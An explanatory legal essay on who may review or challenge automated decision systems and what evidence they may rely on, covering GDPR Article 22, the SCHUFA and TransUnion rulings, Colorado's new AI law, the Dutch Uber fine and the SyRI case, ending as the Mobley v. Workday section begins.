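# Who may oversee AI decision systems, and what evidence those systems may rely on

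## What standing, authority and admissibility mean for an automated decision

An AI decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or that produces a score, flag, ranking or summary on which such decisions rest. Lenders use these systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applicants, parole boards to estimate who will reoffend, and welfare agencies to pay or withhold benefits. When someone thinks a system has got a case wrong, the legal questions are who may review, challenge or overrule it, and what evidence may count in both the original decision and the challenge. Lawyers long ago answered these questions for decisions by human officials, using the terms standing, authority and admissibility. Much of the present difficulty comes from applying those answers to software.

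Much of the current law comes from two European Union statutes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), governs what organisations may do with personal data. Its Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a qualified right not to be subject to a solely automated decision (one in which no person takes a meaningful part) that has legal or similarly significant effects. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on those who build or use AI systems according to the risk involved. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as benefit decisions, to 2 December 2027.

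### The benefits-office case

This section uses an invented case to define its terms. A woman with two part-time jobs receives housing support from a city benefits office. The office has bought a fraud-detection model from a software company. Each month the model uses data on every claimant, including payroll records, changes of address and postcode, to produce a fraud score between 0 and 100. Office policy is to suspend payments at scores of 80 or above, once a clerk has approved. The woman scores 91. The clerk, who has forty other files to review that morning, sees the score and the words "high risk" and approves the suspension. The woman receives a letter saying that her payments have stopped "following a review of your circumstances". Nobody has established whether she did anything wrong. She does not know that one of the payroll records behind her score counts a month's wages twice.

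The software company is the provider, the organisation that builds or supplies the system. The benefits office is the deployer, the institution that uses the system to make decisions. The claimant is the affected person, someone whose rights or interests the decision changes. The clerk is the human reviewer, a person in the deploying institution who checks the system's output and may depart from it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the AI Act's definitions, uses "provider" and "deployer" in much the same way, based on what an organisation does. An office that wrote its own model and put it into service under its own name would therefore be both.

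### Standing and the merits

Standing is the entitlement to start a review or challenge and have it heard. The claimant has a strong case for standing because the office stopped her money, and that case would be just as strong if she had lied on every form. The review itself decides whether she is right. It is also common for someone to be right but lack standing. A retired statistician next door might correctly work out that the model overrates people with two employers, yet no tribunal would have to listen to her.

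A court can dismiss a case for lack of standing without ruling on its merits. Danielle Citron gives an example in *Technological Due Process* (2008), a study of automated government in the United States. In July 2007 a federal appeals court dismissed a constitutional challenge to the Terrorist Surveillance Program, which searched telephone and email records for people who fitted terrorist profiles. The court found that the plaintiffs lacked standing and did not decide whether the programme was lawful.

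A person with standing can contest a decision, which means challenging whether it was correct. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) treats an explanation of the decision as necessary for an effective challenge but insufficient by itself. The office could explain that a score of 91 triggers suspension and still refuse to consider a claim that the payroll record is wrong.

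### Authority and expertise

Authority is the power to examine a system and to change, stop or overrule what it does. Different people can hold different parts of it. The clerk may overrule the score in one file, a tribunal may restore the payments, and a regulator may be able to order the office to stop using the model.

Knowing how the model works confers none of these powers. The provider's engineer probably understands the score better than anyone but has no power to pay the claimant, and the clerk who has that power may not know what affects the score. Citron found the same separation in real systems. In 2005, Florida's online benefits form had no option for a relative claiming on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such claims. Eligibility workers could not correct the omission because the form was the only way to apply. (This account comes from a legal petition against the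 state, which settled and agreed to fix the form.) The programmers could have corrected it. Programmers make policy each time they turn a complicated rule into code, and Citron's complaint is that they have neither properly delegated authority to do so nor the expertise to do it well.

### Admissibility, weight and burden of proof

Admissibility determines whether a decision-maker may consider a piece of evidence at all. Weight is how much admitted evidence should count. The burden of proof determines which side loses if nobody proves the disputed fact.

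The score of 91 raises all of these questions. A statute might forbid suspending anyone's payments on the basis of a fraud score, and the clerk would then have to ignore the score, however accurate it is. If the score is admissible, the clerk still has to judge whether 91 means fraud is nearly certain or has a one-in-four chance. If the evidence doesn't show whether the claimant earned the disputed wages, the burden of proof determines whether her payments resume.

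Giving an automated result too much weight can, in practice, have the same effect as reversing the burden of proof. The Federal Parent Locator Service, an American system that matches databases to find parents who owe child support, has confused people with similar names. In one case, which Citron takes from press reports, the system wrongly identified a man as owing $206,000. Whatever the formal burden of proof was, he had to prove the mistake himself, and he and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince a California prosecutor's office.

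Admissibility also governs what evidence the affected person may present. A tribunal should not refuse to read a letter from an employer just because the model has no field for one. Landau and colleagues argue that a right to contest must include the right to present legally relevant factors that the automated process left out. In their example, if the legal test is "medical necessity", the programmed criteria cannot be the only way to meet it.

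### Three kinds of evidence

Much confusion about "the evidence" in such cases comes from running together three things.

Inputs are the information about a person or case that the system uses to reach its output. Here they include the payroll records, the address history and the postcode. An input may be a proxy that stands in for another fact, as a postcode does where it tracks ethnicity. The output is the score of 91, which the clerk treats as evidence of fraud. To test the score, a challenger needs evidence about the system, including what data the provider trained the model on, why the threshold is 80, how often people who score above 80 turn out to be honest, and which version ran that month.

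The office cannot cover all of this with one rule. If it admitted only verified payroll data as input, the score might still be a poor guide to fraud, since, as Landau and colleagues point out, a probabilistic tool makes some errors even when everyone has done everything properly. Adding a rule that no score may stop a payment without some independent sign of fraud would protect the claimant better, but it would not settle whether her postcode should have gone into the model. Neither rule would help her much if she could not find out that the postcode was used or what the error rate was. For that she needs a disclosure rule, which would not by itself stop the office from using a bad model.

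The AI Act's definitions reflect part of this division. The European Commission's text defines "input data" as the data from which a system produces an output, and outputs include predictions, recommendations and decisions. It defines "instructions for use" as information the provider gives the deployer about the system's purpose and proper use. That definition does not mention the affected person, so any access she has to the instructions must come from another rule.

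An example from Citron shows why evidence about the system matters even to someone with a simple complaint. A woman in Colorado who is staying temporarily with her sister applies for food stamps, the American food-aid benefit. Federal law counts a person as homeless during a stay of up to 90 days in someone else's home. The caseworker enters the facts, the state's software classifies the woman as not homeless, and the caseworker adopts the result. The mistake might be in the facts the caseworker typed, in a coded rule that wrongly excludes anyone staying with relatives, or in the caseworker's answer to whether the applicant was a "beggar", a question the software included although no federal or state policy called for it. The woman cannot tell which, so she does not know whether to dispute a fact about herself or a rule that applies to everyone.

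The benefits-office claimant would be in the same position even if she learned of the duplicated wages. The payroll agency may have made an error only in her file, or the provider's software may duplicate the records of everyone with two employers.

### Why procedures built for officials fit badly

In the Anglo-American tradition, a government that wants to take away someone's liberty or property owes that person due process. The main parts, according to *Big Data and Due Process*, are the rights to know the allegations, to review and contest the evidence, to be heard, and to appeal. Citron's article was an early statement of how automation weakens these rights. American administrative law had separated deciding individual cases, which required a hearing for the person affected, from making general rules, which required a chance for the public to comment. She argued that software does both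 at once, because programmers alter rules when they code them and the code then decides cases. The people affected get neither an adequate hearing nor a chance to comment.

An automated decision first weakens the hearing, because there is no witness to question. In cases about Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, courts require a hearing at which the claimant can cross-examine adverse witnesses before an impartial decision-maker. Cross-examining the clerk would establish only that the screen showed 91. The hearing officer may also share the clerk's trust in the number, and the law offers little remedy for that. Citron notes that courts usually disqualify an adjudicator for a personal connection with a party, which does not include a general tendency to believe computers.

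An expert who could read the code could replace the missing witness, but American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed using a cost-benefit test from the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The test weighs the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the government's interests, including cost. Citron expected most requests for experts to fail the test, and thought it weighed their costs and benefits wrongly. When nine suspended school pupils asked for full hearings in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court could reasonably worry about paying for the same hearing in every later suspension. But when an expert finds a software fault, the agency pays for the discovery once and every later case benefits.

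A court that looks at one claimant asks whether the loss an expert's work is expected to prevent in that case is greater than the expert's fee. Citron's version first multiplies that loss by the number of cases the same fault would reach. Suppose an expert charges €20,000 and would prevent an expected loss of €1,500 per case. For one claimant, the expert costs more than the work would save. If the wage-duplication fault would affect 400 people, the preventable loss is €600,000, or 30 times the fee.

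This seems right, but only if the finding leads to a correction in the code. A tribunal with authority over only the claimant's own payments can restore them and leave the fault in place, in which case the other 399 people gain nothing. The argument is also stronger for hand-written rules than for a model that learned its scoring from data, because a programmer can correct one rule, whereas retraining a model may change the scores of people who had no complaint.

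Between September 2004 and April 2007, according to Citron, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, which produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the decisions throughout. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income limits that no law authorised, and the state took about two years to remove it after newspapers reported the problem. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 per cent before the launch to 7.4 per cent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 per cent, though those figures do not separate bad code from other mistakes. Citron calls Colorado a worst case. She worries that a system with fewer errors would not have been audited, and its unlawful rules might have stayed in place.

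Responsibility for such errors is hard to assign when provider and deployer have each built part of the system. In Colorado, a private company, EDS, built and ran the engine that applied the rules, while state programmers wrote and maintained the rules. A claimant's dispute is with the agency, but the agency may be unable to explain the system it bought. Katyal (2026), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay first published in 2022, describes a 27-year-old West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid budget fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when a vendor began using a proprietary algorithm. She won her due process claim. The court found no "ascertainable standards" behind the figure and no information about which factors the algorithm used. Her case is the closest real parallel to the benefits-office case, and it suggests that a court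 can hold the use of a vendor's system unlawful without working out how the system reached its result.

Citron proposed relying less on individual hearings and more on officials who test the system themselves, an approach lawyers call inquisitorial. Most of her evidence came from systems that applied written rules or matched names across databases. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extended the argument to predictive scores, and asked for regulators with power to test scoring systems and a meaningful chance for individuals to challenge decisions based on them. Predictive scores are harder to check than written rules. An auditor could find the errors in Colorado's code by comparing it with the statute, but no statute sets the correct fraud score for a particular claimant. Anyone who tests the model therefore has to work from its error rates, which describe groups of claimants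 rather than individual claimants.

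## Who may challenge a decision made about them

Whatever a model's error rate, a challenge normally begins with one person who thinks it went wrong about her. The benefits-office claimant is the obvious person to challenge the suspension of her own payments. The argument for letting her do so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever makes a decision owes correction of its errors to anyone on whom it has a serious effect.
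2. Nobody will correct those errors unless the affected person can trigger a review.
3. So the affected person must have the power to trigger a review.

Both premises look obvious in her case, but less obvious for an applicant who would have lost anyway or a rival who lost because of a mistake about someone else.

### The applicant who would have lost anyway

Suppose a lender refuses a man a mortgage. Its system mixed his records with his cousin's and gave him a credit score of 540 instead of the correct 690. But he earns too little for the loan, so the lender would have refused him at either score. If only the outcome matters, the lender owes him nothing.

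The lender claims it would have refused the applicant even without the false score, but nobody knows whether that is true until the decision is reviewed. A rule that gave standing only to people whose result would change would require him to win his case before he could start it. The false score can also hurt him elsewhere, since the next lender may have a lower minimum income and refuse him because of the score alone. The lender therefore owes him a correction and a new decision based on the right facts, though that decision may be another refusal.

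In *Northeastern Florida Chapter of the Associated General Contractors v. Jacksonville* (1993), building contractors challenged a city programme that reserved some contracts for businesses owned by women or minorities. The US Supreme Court held that they could sue without showing they would otherwise have won a contract, because being unable to compete on an equal footing was itself an injury. That case concerned a deliberate rule, however, and a court might not extend the ruling to a mistake in one person's file.

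### The rival who lost because of someone else's score

Suppose an employer's system ranks 300 applicants for one job. It misreads one woman's three years of experience as thirteen and puts her first. The man in second place loses the job to her, although every fact the system holds about him is correct.

If the employer owes people correction only of errors about themselves, it owes the rival nothing. The false record is the woman's, and she has no reason to complain because she gained from it. The premise therefore has to cover any error that affected the person complaining, no matter whose file it is in. But then all 299 losing candidates could say that they might have come second, and a reviewer would have to open the winner's file to answer any of them. The winner may also have left her old job already. An employer could address some of these problems by checking the ranking without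 showing the rival anyone's data, and by deciding separately whether he should get the job, some money or nothing.

The rival's case also weakens the claim that errors stay uncorrected unless the affected person can trigger a review. He has a motive to request one but no way of knowing that he should. An auditor who compared the system's figures with the original CVs would find the mistake without a request from him. Citron's proposal that officials test systems themselves is based on the same point.

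The person affected by a decision often holds the one fact that exposes an error. For example, a benefits claimant knows that her employer paid her once that month, and probably nobody at the benefits office or the software company does. The case for letting affected people trigger a review is therefore strongest for mistakes they can recognise themselves. They can use that power only if someone first tells them that a decision has gone against them.

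### What Article 22 prohibits and allows

Article 22 of the GDPR lets people challenge solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, European Union or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or the person has explicitly consented. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, doubt that consent can work for credit scoring, because someone who withheld it would probably suffer for doing so, and consent given under that pressure would not be free. They think a lender has a better case under the contract exception.

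An organisation that relies on the exception for contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a statute, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that statute, but the EU's Court of Justice has read the preamble as requiring at least the same three. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, face a further restriction.

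The court has held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, even though it is worded as a "right", and that a breach does not depend on the individual invoking it. An organisation that makes unlawful automated decisions about 10,000 people has broken the rule 10,000 times, even if none of them complains.

The weak point of Article 22 is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The argument from being affected depends on how badly a decision hurts someone, whereas Article 22 also depends on how the institution reached it. If the clerk in the benefits office seriously examined the file, the claimant cannot use Article 22 to contest the suspension, even though her wages are still in the file twice. The GDPR separately lets her see and correct her personal data, but correcting the payroll record does not entitle her to have the office reconsider her payments.

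If the clerk merely approved whatever the screen showed, Article 22 probably applies. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, say the European position requires meaningful human involvement, which rubber-stamping does not provide. They add that if a reviewer never departs from the system's recommendation, this suggests the review is not real. But the claimant sees only one decision and cannot tell from it how often the clerk disagrees with the model.

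In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of when organisations may make them. It would also let a company rely on contractual necessity even where a person could have made the decision. The proposal does not appear to have become law. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), a law firm's note from May, reports that the EU has not loosened its limits on automated recruitment, and Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), published in November, lists no recent EU amendments other than those to the AI Act.

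### SCHUFA and the company that produced the score

The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in a case about a German credit agency, SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

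OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* explains that before the ruling, companies generally believed, as SCHUFA did, that a human step at the end kept Article 22 from applying. The court held instead that the term "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated scores automatically. The score also had a significant effect, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the agency that produces it makes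 an automated decision.

The court also had a practical reason for treating the score as a decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as one, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. Treating the score as a decision requires SCHUFA, which has that information, to explain it.

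Boardman and Lölfing doubt the ruling's premise because, in their experience, credit agencies' contracts usually tell lenders not to rely on the score alone. If lenders do give serious weight to other things, the score is not a decision and Article 22 does not apply to the agency. This objection is not very strong, since the Wiesbaden court made a finding about what lenders did, and a contract shows only what they promised. But it identifies a real difficulty. The same score of 540 might be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that refuses everyone below 600, and not when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that reads the whole application. The agency may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with, and the applicant almost certainly doesn't. She would need the bank's refusal figures to prove how the bank used her score.

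OQ waited more than five years after her complaint for this answer, and it did not settle her case. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute on credit scoring authorised what SCHUFA did.

The ruling would help the benefits-office claimant if clerks approve nearly every suspension at scores of 80 or above, because her score would then play the same determining role as the score in OQ's case. But the office might be able to rely on a law authorising automated decisions to detect fraud, which the GDPR's preamble contemplates. If such a law existed, she could claim human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest the score, but she could not object to the use of automation itself.

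### Looser and wider thresholds

The United Kingdom kept a version of Article 22 when it left the European Union, then relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The rules still apply to largely the same decisions, which are significant ones made without meaningful human involvement. But an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make such decisions unless it uses especially sensitive data. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

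This may be a smaller loss than it sounds for someone who wants a wrong decision corrected, because she can still trigger a review. She can no longer argue that the institution should not have automated the decision. More also depends on people knowing they can object. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance in spring 2026. According to Dechert, the regulator thinks general information, or a pointer to another company's privacy policy, is unlikely to be enough for job applicants.

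The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed in May 2026, has a wider trigger. From 1 January 2027, it imposes duties when a system's output "materially influences" a decision in areas such as jobs, housing, credit or education. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Clerical uses do not count.

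| | What triggers the rights | May an institution use such a system? | What if a person seriously checks each case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Only under one of three exceptions | The rule usually does not apply |
| UK: 2025 Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Generally yes, with safeguards; sensitive data restricted | The rule does not apply |
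| Colorado: SB 26-189 | An adverse outcome that the system's output materially influenced | Yes, with notices and rights | The rule may still apply |

The last column matters most for the argument from being affected. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a manager who receives several hundred applications, has software rank them and mainly interviews the people at the top. The manager chooses whom to hire, but the ranking may still have materially influenced the result. In the EU, a rejected applicant would have to argue that the manager's part was not meaningful, or that the ranking was itself the decision. (California is closer to Europe here, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes, because qualified human involvement can take a system outside its rules.)

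Colorado's wording still leaves the problem of proving influence, since a manager can say she would have rejected the same person without the ranking. *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (National Law Review, 2026) describes an interim draft of the state's rules that addressed this problem. The draft presumed that the output had influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw it and the decision matched it, unless the employer could show otherwise. Putting the burden on the employer seems right, because the applicant has only a rejection letter, while the employer has the records and can say what else the manager considered.

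### What a person in Colorado can ask for

A company must give notice before it uses a covered system, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within thirty days of an adverse outcome, the company must give a more useful notice that describes the decision and the system's part in it in plain language, and explains how to get more information and what rights the person has. That information includes the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, so far as the developer has supplied these. A company may withhold trade secrets but must say that it is doing so.

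The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) went further and required the company to disclose a score that was a principal reason for the outcome. In one of its examples, a landlord who charges a larger deposit must tell the tenant that she received a risk score of 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score, so she knows which records to check. The October draft kept this requirement.

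She can then have factually wrong personal data corrected and ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration of the decision. The statute does not require a company to correct opinions, predictions or scores. The mortgage applicant with a score of 540 could therefore have his cousin's debts removed from the data but could not demand a change to the score itself. For the correction to affect the decision, he needs the lender to reconsider it, which the statute requires only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

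Colorado adopted its final AI rules on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that whether a company must review a decision depends on factors including the possible harm to the consumer, the cost of review, technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence.

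Companies that make many small decisions can most easily claim that review costs too much. Suppose an online lender refuses 20,000 small loans a year, one refused applicant in ten asks for a review, and each review takes half an hour. That makes 1,000 hours a year, or a little more than half of one full-time job. A lender of that size would struggle to argue that this cost is unreasonable. If each review took a specialist five hours, the total would be 10,000 hours and the lender would have a much stronger argument. The limit therefore gives companies some reason to buy systems whose decisions are hard to review. Counting "technical feasibility" in a company's favour strengthens that incentive, unless regulators ask why the company chose a system it could not check.

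This limit is hard to reconcile with the claim that institutions *owe* it to people to correct errors. It can be defended as a way to ration money, since money spent reviewing trivial refusals can't be spent on anything else. But cost alone should not defeat a request when the applicant has already shown that a fact was wrong, because the reviewer then has little to investigate and only has to decide whether the correct fact changes the result.

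People can ask a company for a review under the Colorado Act, but they cannot sue under it if the company wrongly refuses. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and until 2030 he must normally give a company sixty days to fix a violation before suing. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that a court order in a suit against the law currently bars him from enforcing it. People keep their existing rights to sue, for instance over discrimination.

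The benefits-office claimant would do worse still, because her city office would fall outside the Act on two grounds. The Act lists public benefits as a covered area, but its definition of a consequential decision excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. The state's Department of Law also considers the Act inapplicable to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). This gap is odd, given the record of Colorado's own benefits software.

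### Concrete injury in American federal courts

Even where an American statute lets people sue, a federal court may refuse to hear the case. The Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court takes this to require a concrete injury. A company's breach of a statute is not enough by itself. The leading decision on how this applies to false data is *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021).

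TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold lenders an alert for customers whose names appeared on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people American businesses may not deal with. Its software compared only first and last names. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in 2011, the dealer's credit check returned a warning that his name matched the list, and the dealer refused to sell to him. Ramirez sued on behalf of himself and everyone else TransUnion had sent a similar notice over about seven months. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to use reasonable procedures to keep reports accurate and lets consumers sue bureaus that do not.

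TransUnion had sent reports with the alert to businesses for 1,853 of the 8,185 class members. For the other 6,332, the alert stayed in TransUnion's files during the period the case covered. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 had standing to claim damages for the inaccurate files, although TransUnion had been equally careless with all the class members and Congress had given all of them a right to sue.

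The majority looked for an older kind of lawsuit that resembled the new one, and chose defamation. Telling a third party that someone may be a terrorist harms his reputation, but an insulting letter left in its author's desk drawer does not, because nobody reads it. The majority accepted that a serious risk of future harm can justify an order to prevent it. But it held that people cannot get damages for a risk that never came about unless exposure to the risk itself harmed them, and the 6,332 had not shown that.

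Justice Thomas argued in dissent that people could traditionally sue over a violation of their own legal rights, even if it caused them no other loss. He also pointed out that the ruling binds only federal courts, so people like the 6,332 might take their claims to state courts.

### A false flag that nobody sent

The desk drawer comparison suits a credit bureau poorly because, unlike the author of a private note, a bureau keeps files in order to send them to lenders on request. TransUnion had sent out 22.6 per cent of the class's alerts in seven months. If that rate had continued, and every member had been equally likely to apply for credit, businesses would have received 59 per cent of the alerts within two years. The true figure would probably have been lower, because some people apply for credit often and others almost never. Even so, a good many of the 6,332 members whose alerts had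 not been sent would have been in Ramirez's position if they had tried to buy a car.

There is a strong case for letting people have an alert removed before it leads to a refusal, because removal is easy and would prevent the injury. European law already takes this approach to correction, since the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate whether or not anyone has relied on it. Article 22 of the GDPR would not help, because an unused score has not yet significantly affected anyone.

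Damages are harder to justify, because someone who never applied for credit has lost nothing that money would replace. The best argument for paying her anyway is deterrence. If TransUnion pays only for the alerts it sent, it compensates fewer than a quarter of the people it wrongly flagged and has less reason to spend money on comparing dates of birth. But a regulator's fine could supply the same incentive without assuming that each of the 6,332 people whose alerts were never sent had suffered a loss. An unsent alert should therefore count as enough harm to demand a correction, but probably not to claim compensation.

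A test based on sending also works poorly when one institution both keeps the flag and acts on it. Suppose the benefits office raises its threshold to 95, so that the claimant's score of 91 no longer stops her payments. When she next reports a change in her hours, a clerk sees the words "high risk" and asks her for six months of bank statements. The flag never left the office, but she has lost time because of it, and it may have delayed a payment. A court might well treat the delay as an injury, but she would first have to discover that the flag had caused it.

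## Who may challenge a system on behalf of others

The benefits-office claimant is unlikely to bring a case over a request for bank statements, even if she traces it to the duplicated wages. But the same fault may have raised the scores of thousands of other people. Representative standing is the entitlement to start a challenge for people like them, and the argument for it runs as follows:

1. Some errors cost each person too little to justify a challenge, or are invisible from a single file.
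2. Discrimination often shows only when someone compares many cases.
3. If people can challenge decisions only one at a time, institutions will rarely have to correct errors like these.
4. So someone must be able to act for the group.

A system that wrongly takes €40 from each of 25,000 people takes €1 million in total, but nobody will pay a lawyer to recover €40.

Suppose a hiring tool gives interviews to 30 per cent of applicants under forty and 24 per cent of equally qualified older ones. A rejected fifty-year-old can't tell from her own rejection whether the tool discriminates, because it rejects most people of any age. An employer with 50 older applicants would interview about 12 of them instead of 15, and chance often produces a gap of three. Across 5,000 older applicants the gap would be about 300, which chance would almost never produce, so only someone who can combine the cases has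 evidence of discrimination.

The argument does not specify who should bring the challenge. It could be a regulator, a charity, a trade union, or one of the affected people suing on behalf of the others.

### The Uber drivers

Brahim Ben Ali, from the outskirts of Lille, drove for Uber from 2015 to 2019. According to Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*, he wanted to know why other drivers earned more than he did, so he asked Uber for all the data it held about him. He says the company refused or sent only part of the data. After he helped organise protests in 2019, Uber disconnected him from the app without explanation. He believed an algorithm had made the decision but couldn't prove it. PersonalData.IO, an association in Geneva, helped him and other drivers get their data, and together they partly worked out how the system operated. TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic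 digital rights victory* reports that, in another case, an Amsterdam court rejected Uber's argument that drivers abuse their rights by coordinating their data requests.

Article 80 of the GDPR lets people mandate a non-profit body to complain on their behalf. A group of 171 French drivers took their complaints to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights organisation, which filed a collective complaint with the CNIL, the French data protection regulator. The CNIL's *Automated decisions: UBER fined nearly EUR 825 million* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, but PersonalData.IO's *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) dates it to 2019. According to LDH's *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024), the drivers needed the data to argue in French employment courts that they were employees.

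Under the GDPR, one national regulator takes the lead when a company operates across borders. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the complaint went to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, and the CNIL worked with it on the evidence and the draft decision. The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024 for unlawfully sending their data outside the European Union. In a third decision, dated 17 August 2026 and published four days later, it fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated deactivations.

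*When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the authority's statement at length. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. It suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. The authority found that no human assessed these cases, which broke the GDPR's prohibition on fully automated decisions, and that Uber had told drivers too little about the decisions. It also said Uber had since stopped the violations. According to Reuters, the signs of fraud included unnecessary detours. The software might mistake a detour around a closed road for one of these.

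Uber disputes the facts. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never permanently removed a suspected driver without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports Uber as saying that it *no longer* permanently deactivates accounts by automated means alone. This suggests that it once did, which would contradict its statement to Reuters, although the difference may come from a reporter's paraphrase.

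Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year of the period and excludes temporary suspensions, and the authority has not published a total. The fine is also tied to Uber's size. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts it at about 1.85 per cent of the company's 2025 turnover, below the legal maximum of 4 per cent.

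Uber has appealed. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a 4 November note by the law firm Mills & Reeve, mentions the appeal but no outcome. Uber is still contesting the fines from 2023 and 2024, so none of the three is final.

The case supports the argument about hidden errors better than the one about small losses. Losing an account deprives a driver of income, which is reason enough to complain alone. Ben Ali had that reason but made no progress until the drivers pooled their data and an organisation took up the complaint.

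The drivers have gained little so far, since a fine goes to the state. Ben Ali and PersonalData.IO's founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, are preparing a collective claim for compensation with around 19,000 drivers. Ben Ali thinks it could be worth about €40,000 per driver, or €760 million in total. Worker Info Exchange International, a group led by a former British driver, has filed a separate action in Amsterdam on behalf of around 240,000 drivers. That action concerns the software that sets pay and allocates work, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026). Uber rejects the allegations.

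### SyRI and the organisations that sued the Dutch state

The drivers at least knew that they had lost their accounts, but people whom a government system flags for investigation may not know they have been flagged. The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined data from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing fraud, such as benefits fraud.

The Hague District Court's *Uitspraak Nº C-09-550982-HA ZA 18-388 (English)* (2020) lists five organisations and two private individuals as claimants against the state. The organisations included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and the foundation Privacy First. The trade union confederation FNV joined on the claimants' side. On 5 February 2020 the court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights and had no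 binding effect. *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, a summary by the Dutch judiciary (Rechtspraak), gives as the main reason that nobody could sufficiently see or verify how the state applied the system.

Dutch law lets a foundation or association sue to protect the similar interests of other people, so the organisations could challenge the legislation as a whole without first finding someone whom SyRI had wrongly flagged. An American federal court would probably have first asked who had suffered a concrete injury, as the Supreme Court did in *TransUnion*. That question works poorly for a secret system, because the secrecy that makes the system objectionable also prevents anyone from identifying who was injured.

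But the victory did little for people who wanted to check their own cases. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* records that the court refused to order the state to disclose the risk models it had used or to destroy the data it had already collected. The state announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal. SyRI could no longer flag people, but someone it had flagged in 2018 still could not find out whether the flag was a mistake.

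### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday software, and all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California on behalf of himself and others in his position, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

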